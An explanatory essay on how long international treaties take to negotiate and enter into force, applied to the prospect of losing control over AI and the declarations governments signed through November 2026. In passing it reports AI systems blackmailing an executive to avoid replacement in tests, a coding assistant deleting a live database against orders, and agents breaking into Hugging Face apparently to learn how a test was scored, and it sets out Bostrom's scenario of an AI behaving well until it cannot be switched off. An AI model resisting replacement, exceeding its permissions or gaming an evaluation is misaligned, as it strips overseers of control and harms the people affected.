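For a long time, hardly anyone had measured how long negotiations last. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, collected data on 170 agreements, including the length of the talks, the number of states and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 negotiations. When an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks took longer, but talks on other subjects took less time.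 One possible reason is that governments welcome a draft from a health or environment agency but guard their military affairs more closely.

The clearest evidence on group size comes from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months to negotiate on average. They used a standard statistical model of waiting times:

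h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal at time t, and h₀(t) is the baseline rate. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the logarithm of the number of countries, and each β measures how that feature changes the rate. For this logarithm, β was −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.642), or about 0.64, a drop of roughly a third. Including countries from more than one region halves the rate. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

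Global trade rounds have lengthened in a similar way. The first round, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took six months. The Uruguay Round involved 123 and lasted from 1986 to 1994, and governments never completed the round they began in Doha in 2001. But the agenda also grew. The first round dealt with tariffs on goods, while the Uruguay Round also covered services and patents, so the number of countries cannot explain all of the added time.

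More demanding trade agreements also take longer to negotiate and ratify, as the economist Florian Mölders found in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (2016). In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, democracies generally finished faster than autocracies, perhaps because their leaders wanted a success before the next election. But democracies became reluctant once an agreement required new commitments in about a fifth or more of the provisions they normally accept.

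How long an agreement is meant to last also affects how long it takes to negotiate. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*). Governments have more reason to hold out for good terms if they expect to live with them indefinitely. An end date could therefore speed up an agreement, but governments would have to renew it, and the Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits expired without a full replacement.

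Most of these studies cover only talks that succeeded. Konken and Lee (2020) found that nearly a third of American and Canadian attempts at investment treaties failed. The failed talks they counted, which included talks on trade agreements, lasted a total of 1,137 months. The average length of successful talks is therefore a poor forecast for talks that have just begun.

### From signature to law

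Ratification often takes as long as the talks. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) measured how long 61 environmental treaties took after adoption to come into effect in 30 European countries and the European Community. The average was 4.2 years. An earlier study by her colleague Bertram Spector found an average of 5.8 years for 33 agreements on worldwide problems.

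| Group | Average years from adoption |
|---|---|
| Treaties on the atmosphere | 2.5 |
| Treaties on rivers and seas | 5.2 |
| Nordic countries, all treaties | 3.5 |
| Rest of Europe, all treaties | 4.3 |

Korula found no significant difference in speed between communist and other governments. She had expected communist governments to be faster, since their parliaments approved whatever the leadership wanted. She suggests that rival interests inside their bureaucracies caused as much delay as open debate did in the West.

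Countries ratified sooner where more people worried about climate change, but later where more people worried about their local drinking water. The second correlation was stronger, at 0.77. Korula thinks local concerns may compete with international ones for attention. The opinion data covered only 14 countries and the European Community, so a few unusual countries could have produced either result. Her averages include only treaties that a country eventually accepted, which makes ratification look faster than it was.

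A crisis speeds up signatures more reliably than ratifications. By September 2001, 42 states had signed a UN treaty against the financing of terrorism. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, reports that the number rose to 131 within three months of the attacks on the United States, but many of those states took much longer to ratify the treaty. Elsig and Milewicz also studied 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005 and found that states with larger delegations at the talks signed sooner but did not ratify sooner. Diplomats become attached to a text they helped write, but they have little influence over parliaments at home.

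### Six months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a nuclear power station in Sweden had detected the fallout. Other governments lost two days in which they could have warned farmers and tested food.

In May 1986 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked government experts to draft two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the country affected. The experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted them at a special session on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

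The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states, and three gave it on the day of adoption. It entered into force on 27 October, according to the agency's introduction to the text. The assistance convention also needed only three states but did not enter into force until February 1987.

Several conditions made this speed possible:

- Nobody disputed the harm or its cause, so governments did not need a scientific assessment first.
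- The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance in 1984 and 1985. The experts could adapt these instead of starting from nothing.
- The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself called for an early-warning system in May, so the government with the most to be embarrassed about did not block the treaty.
- Every country stood to gain from being warned, and none had to close a reactor.

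The last condition was probably the most important. According to the IAEA's summary, the convention obliges a state to report an accident's time, place and nature, along with other data needed to assess it. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The convention doesn't specify those amounts, so the government of the country where the accident happened first judges whether the duty applies. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is optional.

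None of this made reactors safer, and states adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations only in June 1994, eight years after the accident. Even that convention relies on general duties and mutual review rather than numerical standards. The 1986 convention, which now has 136 parties according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, is still useful, because a few hours' warning lets a neighbouring country hand out iodine tablets and keep cows off contaminated grass. But it is evidence only that states can agree quickly to share information, which is much easier than agreeing to limit an industry.

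### What the shortcuts cost

Governments can save time by negotiating in a small group, which works best when its members cause most of the danger. Three powers agreed on the partial test ban after setting aside their dispute over inspections, but France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere.

A low ratification threshold also helps, though less than one might expect. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists about fifty agreements. The intellectual property treaties typically needed five ratifications and took about three and a half years to enter into force, while the others typically needed twenty but took a little under two years. The Convention on the Rights of the Child entered into force in nine months, while a 1973 agreement on classifying pictures in trademarks took twelve years to gather five members. A low threshold cannot make governments care about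 a treaty, but it does stop a few reluctant states from delaying it for everyone else, as they did with Kyoto. The treaty may then bind only countries that contribute little to the problem.

States can also agree to *provisional application*, which means following a treaty before it enters into force. The main world trade agreement operated this way for more than forty years. The countries that signed the 1979 convention on air pollution also decided to start work at once, and held yearly meetings before it was in force. They later paid 3.4 million dollars in voluntary contributions to keep the monitoring network running while they ratified the protocol that would fund it, as Korula recounts. Provisional application is a weaker commitment, because a state can usually end it just by giving notice, and its parliament may object to following rules it has never approved.

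Opt-out procedures are quicker for routine changes. Under a 1944 aviation treaty, a council of governments adopts standards for aircraft noise and engine emissions, which bind every member that does not announce different rules within sixty days. States cannot opt out of the ozone adjustments at all. Both procedures let officials impose new duties without a vote in parliament, so governments have mainly accepted them for technical matters or within limits they had already agreed.

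National laws can come before any treaty, as the spray-can bans did. Kummer Peiry notes that governments with strict laws then tend to press for the same rules abroad, so that their companies are not at a disadvantage. Until they succeed, foreign competitors may gain business, and some of the pollution may move abroad with it.

Deadlines are easy to set and have a fairly good record. Kummer Peiry names five environmental negotiations that had a deadline, and four of them met it. The more recent pandemic and plastics talks both missed theirs. A deadline seems to help when the remaining differences are small, but otherwise it may force negotiators to choose between a weak text and none.

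Governments most often save time by settling for a weaker agreement. In the 1980s, reports that companies were dumping toxic waste in poor countries caused a scandal. Switzerland, Hungary and Senegal proposed a treaty in 1987, and governments adopted the Basel Convention two years later, in 1989. African countries had wanted to ban the trade completely, but industrial countries refused, and the talks nearly failed before the environmental group Greenpeace suggested a compromise. The convention allowed shipments if the receiving country consented. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment that banned exports of hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries, but it did not enter into force until December 2019, thirty years after governments adopted the convention.

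Accepting the compromise was still reasonable. It gave poor countries a legal right to refuse waste in the meantime, and nobody knows whether holding out would have won a ban sooner. In the test-ban talks, holding out for more delayed the limits by four years, long enough for the heavy tests of 1961 and 1962 to take place.

### The least willing party

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal explained why consensus tends to produce weak agreements. He was studying fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, where governments had to agree on how much fish to catch. If an agreement needs every important party, and the parties judge each measure only on its own merits, they can adopt no more than the least enthusiastic one will accept. Underdal called this the *law of the least ambitious programme*. For cuts in pollution, it amounts to:

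agreed cut ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

If three governments would accept cuts of at most 80, 50 and 10 per cent, a consensus cannot go beyond 10 per cent, although a majority would support 50.

Negotiators can avoid this limit by voting. In 1979 states adopted the Bonn Convention on migratory animals by a vote, and the United States and Argentina changed their votes from no to abstention. But a government that loses a vote can refuse to join the treaty. Voting therefore works best if states lose something by staying out, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members.

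Governments can also get around Underdal's limit by linking several subjects in one package or by paying reluctant states to take part. The ozone fund brought in China and India this way. Such bargains can strengthen an agreement without speeding it up, because they cost money and larger packages take longer to negotiate.

Underdal's law also describes only what governments will accept at a given moment. In 1986 the Europeans wanted no more than a freeze on CFCs, but a year later they accepted a 50 per cent cut. West Germany changed its mind on sulphur when its own forests seemed to be dying. If the least willing party may soon change its position, waiting can produce a stronger treaty, though damage continues in the meantime.

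Weakening a text for a reluctant state does not guarantee that the state will join. Kummer Peiry describes how the United States used its power to dilute several environmental treaties and then never joined them. The other governments gave up stronger rules without gaining US membership.

A slow negotiation can still produce a weak treaty. The main talks on the Montreal Protocol took nine months and produced real cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, while the pandemic talks took more than three years and produced many weak obligations. Speed and strength both depend on how much governments already want the same thing, and governments have to trade one for the other mainly when they disagree.

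### What governments cannot choose

Some of the faster agreements had advantages that no procedure could have created. Spray-can makers had cheap substitutes for CFCs, and only a handful of companies produced CFCs. Nuclear fallout turned up in children's teeth, whereas people cannot see carbon dioxide or easily connect it with a particular flood.

Governments can influence these conditions, but usually only over years. Regulation gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing substitutes for CFCs, and subsidies helped make solar power cheap. A government cannot make an industry more concentrated, but it can apply a limit at the point in the supply chain where the fewest companies operate. For example, it was far easier to control CFC factories than the owners of millions of refrigerators.

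Governments also cannot ensure that harm becomes visible in time to prevent it, but they can pay for measurements. Monitoring that starts only after a warning adds delay. The OECD's sulphur programme took five years, and the British Antarctic Survey had been recording ozone for almost three decades before it reported the hole.

Procedures are much easier to change. Governments decide how many ratifications a treaty needs, whether it applies provisionally, and whether its parties can tighten the limits by a vote. They can also keep a draft ready. The IAEA's guidelines, written before Chernobyl, effectively served as one.

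Physical inertia is outside their control once the damage has begun, so they can shorten the recovery only by stopping the pollution earlier.

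## How far has international action on AI come since the first warnings?

By the end of November 2026, governments had reached only the first of the six dates for loss of control over AI, and some experts dispute even that one. Governments have signed many declarations since 2023 but have not begun to negotiate binding limits.

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Researchers worry most about *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI can also do harm in other ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon, but the dates here cover only loss of control.

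### Seventy-five years of warnings

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing told a discussion society in Manchester that machines that could learn would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Only a handful of computers existed at the time, and Turing was reasoning about what a learning machine might do. He did not explain how it would take control.

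Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, came closer to an explanation in the journal Science in 1960. A program had recently learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Wiener pointed out that such a machine could act faster than people can intervene, and that it would pursue the purpose they gave it even if that was not what they really wanted. Samuel disputed this in the same journal a few months later, arguing that a machine has no aims beyond its programmer's.

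In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good was mostly hopeful about this, as Arrhenius had been about a warmer climate. He thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a detailed mechanism in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, building on earlier work by others:

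1. Intelligence does not determine aims, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim.
2. Developers cannot easily specify everything people care about, so the aim they give a system may leave out something important.
3. Whatever its aim, a system can usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same aim and gains resources.
4. A system that understands this may behave well while people can still switch it off, and stop once they no longer can.

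Bostrom had no observations of real systems behaving this way. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, took the argument seriously. Another well-known researcher, Andrew Ng, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for research behind today's AI systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no evidence, so its credibility depended on who signed it. Executives may gain from making their products sound powerful, but Hinton had just left Google to speak freely.

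Since the first warnings, AI systems have acted harmfully both in tests and in real use. In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional office scenarios, and some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. That summer, Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. If METR is right, the agents attacked an outside company for a purpose nobody had given them, though they were not seeking power.

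| Candidate warning | What it rested on | What it lacked | Years to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Reasoning about machines that learn | A mechanism | 75 |
| Wiener, 1960 | A mechanism and a draughts program | Support from AI researchers | 66 |
| Good, 1965 | An argument about self-improvement | Much sense of danger | 61 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A detailed mechanism | Observations; wide support | 12 |
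| Extinction statement, 2023 | A published mechanism; leading scientists | Evidence of its own | 3.5 |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Behaviour outside a test | Proof of lasting aims | 0.4 |

The 2023 statement best fits the definition of a credible warning. Its signatories included leading scientists in the field, the mechanism had already been published, and many other experts took them seriously. There is also a good case for 2014, but starting in 2023 is more favorable to governments because it shortens the count by almost nine years.

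### Is there a credible warning at all?

Some experts would reject both dates. They think the panic is exaggerated and distracts from existing problems such as discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and the power of a few companies, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in Hungary's Portfolio. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) contrasts climate change, where the science is fairly clear, with AI, where there is "no consensus". On this view, governments have no established danger to act on.

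One reply is that a warning can be credible without every expert accepting it, as long as other experts take it seriously. Much of the Swedish reaction to Odén's article on acid rain was critical, and nobody had measured any ozone loss when Molina and Rowland published their paper.

The comparison with ozone is limited, though. By 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences had checked the chemistry and estimated a range for the expected ozone loss. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the danger depends on how systems that do not yet exist will behave. Experts disagree about whether a loss of control will happen and how much harm it would do.

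The incidents of 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the dispute a little by showing that AI agents can break out of a test and into someone else's computers. But sceptics can reasonably blame careless testing. Nobody has shown that these systems have lasting aims of their own, so the 2023 warning, even if credible, could still turn out to be wrong.

### Two candidates for a joint assessment

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Bengio leads the scientists who write it. About thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN named experts to advise them. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

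The report resembles an IPCC assessment in scope, but governments do not approve its conclusions, and most UN members take no part in it. The first edition also left open the main question about loss of control, noting that some experts consider such an outcome implausible and others likely.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider mandate. It grew out of a 2024 agreement among UN members and first met in July 2026, according to Chesterman, who worked for the UN body that drew up the proposals behind that agreement. On 21 September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), which Aguirre wrote for the campaign group he leads. The warning came two months after the panel's first meeting and is not a full review of the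 science. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, also voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

Neither body has produced a review of loss of control that most governments accept as the state of the science. If the first *International AI Safety Report* counts as the joint assessment, it came in January 2025, less than two years after the warning. That would be faster than in any of the earlier cases except COVID-19.

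### What governments have signed

| Text | Date | Does it bind states? | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | In general terms |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Only once in force | Not by name |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | September 2026 | No | Yes |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | No | Possibly, through incident reports |
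| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | No | Only through companies' own controls |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | No | Yes, by name |
| Trump–Xi understanding | November 2026 | No, and it is unwritten | Military decisions only |

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments then founded AI safety institutes. Chesterman calls what followed "whiplash". Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit in Paris had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Many attendees thought the summit was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

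Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The OECD (2026) calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI and says its aim is to keep the technology consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September 2026 the Union was still the only party to have ratified, according to Portfolio, so the convention was not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania among the states that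 have signed since December 2025.

Portfolio reports an explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but governments have so far used it mainly to signal support for human rights, and signing is enough to earn them credit for that. Ratification demands more of them because it may require new domestic laws. It would also start the work of a conference of the parties, which could develop firmer expectations over time.

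The convention would do little about loss of control even if it were in force. Its parties must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy, and a government could read that duty broadly. But the text does not mention loss of control, sets no limit on how capable a system may become and exempts national defence. A company could lose control of a system before releasing it, yet the convention also exempts research on unreleased systems unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

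The European Union's own AI Act goes further. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, regulators will watch the most advanced models for systemic risks, including loss of human control, and companies that break the rules face fines based on their worldwide turnover. The act is one region's law, not a treaty between the states where most of the leading companies are based. It most resembles the early bans on CFC spray cans, except that foreign companies must also obey it to sell in Europe.

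### A busy autumn

The attack on Hugging Face led to a rush of diplomacy. On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the head of the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before companies release a model, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

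Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carry on as before. He would rather governments enforced existing European law and the laws against computer attacks, and threatened executives with prison.

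Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed that UN members consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late to halt development, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake, but not too late for shared rules. Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). If governments followed the pattern of the ozone, acid rain and climate treaties, binding limits would come two and a half to six years after the convention.

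On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no other government is a party to it.

The most detailed promises came on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France had called. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists misalignment and loss of control among the risks that a common evaluation framework should cover. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, which matters because a dangerous system might never reach the public. The signatories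 also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations.

The signatories of Macron's Paris Call set no timetable and no penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement.

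### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so an agreement between them could matter more than one among many smaller countries. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel was still not operating by mid-November, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) A working channel would be useful, as the reporting convention after Chernobyl was, but it would not limit what either country builds.

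Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying this to "any military decisions", but also saying that no "major military operation" would start without a human. A drone that picks a single target on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

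VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. A treaty has to be in writing, so the understanding cannot be a treaty, and nobody outside the talks can check what the two leaders promised. Two years earlier, the American government had published a narrower commitment, in which President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

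The Trump administration opposes global rules in general. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people must watch the technology carefully. Bessent argued that American companies need to keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some in the American industry are more worried. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

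American opposition has also shaped the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chairs this year. Before its technology ministers met in September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The meeting ended with a consensus statement, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The agreed principles aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

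The G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), so their summit had produced no result by the end of November. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicts that the summit will concentrate on deregulation and new technology. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain takes over the chair in 2027 and wants to put AI at the front of the agenda.

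Resistance has come from developing countries as well as Washington. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who took part in the UN's 2024 talks on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that these countries suspected at the time that "safety" was a way to keep them from getting the technology. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage the risks.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

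Governments have discussed one kind of AI, *lethal autonomous weapons*, for much longer. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. They are a different problem from misaligned AI because they may do exactly what their makers intended. But the talks involve many of the same governments, and also concern how much people should leave to machines.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. The following year, states began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman reports that they have spent much of the time disputing what an autonomous weapon is and what "meaningful human control" requires. States more able to deploy such weapons have generally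 been less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Most states supported work towards a treaty, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called this a significant achievement.

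The need for consensus does not fully explain the failure, since parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before such weapons were in wide use. Autonomous weapons promise much greater military advantages, and the war in Ukraine has made them harder to oppose. Chesterman notes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy with its defence against Russia. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets on their own in some conflicts.

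More than thirteen years after Heyns's report, states still have no mandate to negotiate limits. Apart from mercury, which took much longer, none of the five earlier cases took that long to reach one. The comparison is loose because Heyns was a lawyer rather than a scientist, and his objections were as much moral as technical.

### The six dates

| Date | Loss of control over AI | What filled the time before it, or stands in the way |
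|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | May 2023 | Decades of argument without observations |
| Joint assessment | Not reached | Disagreement among experts; limited acceptance by governments |
| Mandate to negotiate | Not reached | American opposition; no agreement on what to limit |
| Adoption of binding limits | Not reached | No negotiations |
| Entry into force | Not reached | No treaty with limits |
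| First measured effect | Not reached | No limits to have an effect |

Three and a half years without a mandate is not slow compared with the earlier cases. Only the COVID-19 talks had a mandate sooner, and by then the virus had killed millions of people. If the count starts with Bostrom's book, however, AI has gone more than twelve years without one, slightly longer than acid rain took, the slowest of the five cases.

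## What would such delays mean if a misaligned AI threat moved fast?

A treaty can prevent a danger only if it takes effect before the window for action closes:

warning-to-treaty interval + treaty-to-effect interval < window for action

Among the earlier cases with a measured effect, nuclear testing had the shortest total delay from credible warning to effect, at a little over ten years. Ozone took about twenty. None of these responses would have taken effect in time to stop a danger that became irreversible within ten years of the credible warning.

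Acting late is worse for some dangers than for others. A late climate treaty still helps, because every tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted prevents some warming. A treaty signed after people lost control of an AI system might not help at all, because no government could enforce it against a system that people could no longer stop. The British peer Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites two official reports that describe such an outcome as possible but do not predict it. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and the *International AI Safety Report* described scenarios with no clear way to regain control.

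### Why the window might be short

Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If better systems speed up research, and faster research produces better systems sooner, progress can keep accelerating. Suppose one gain in ability takes twelve months, and each further gain of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The first four gains take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and however many follow, they all fit within 24 months in total. The halving can't continue indefinitely, because experiments take time and chips are scarce, but a few rounds would be enough to turn years of progress into months. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, reports that some economic models predict this degree of acceleration.

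The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. They saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

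The estimate warrants caution because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

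The window may also be short because the warning comes late. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Four months made no difference to the ozone layer, but could be a large part of a window that lasts a year. If Bostrom is right that a misaligned system may behave well until nobody can switch it off, there may be no specific warning at all.

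### What a delay means when ability keeps doubling

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by

2^(t ÷ d)

The same formula describes a spreading virus. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but models released since 2024 suggest about three and a half (*METR Time Horizons*). In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, put it at 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

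The table shows three delays. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took five months after Chernobyl, treaties typically take about two years to enter into force after adoption, and the Pandemic Agreement took roughly five years. The task lengths start from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and are based on a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | A 12-hour task becomes | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | A 12-hour task becomes |
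|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 times | 29 hours | 1.6 times | 20 hours |
| 2 years | 64 times | Almost 5 months of work | 11 times | About 3 weeks of work |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | Almost 200 years of work | 380 times | About 2.3 years of work |

The first row is a reasonable estimate, but the last is not a forecast. After five years, the two doubling times give results that differ by a factor of 86, and nobody knows which will hold. Growth could slow because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips and staff at the present rate, or it could speed up if AI takes over more of the research. At thirteen years, the faster rate gives a factor of about 550 billion, which is meaningless as a task length.

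Even the starting point is uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, which is well over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

The result also depends heavily on how often the system has to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An AI system that had to carry out a long plan without being caught would probably need to succeed much more than half the time.

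Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to mark, while much real work depends on other people and has goals that change along the way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the test results with data on what AI systems do inside the companies that build them. At an 80 per cent success rate, the systems handled real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he raised the figure to allow for faulty tasks, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

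A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if each takes four months, real work would be about twenty months behind the tests. But Naam also reports that the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the tests. If that continues, the doubling times in the table are much too short for real work. However, those four months are a short period to judge from, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

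Greater ability also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. When the number of infections doubles, about twice as many people are ill, but an AI system's time horizon may double without the system doing any harm, because time horizon doesn't measure what the system is trying to do. The arithmetic shows how quickly a rule written for today's systems could become outdated, but not when people would lose control.

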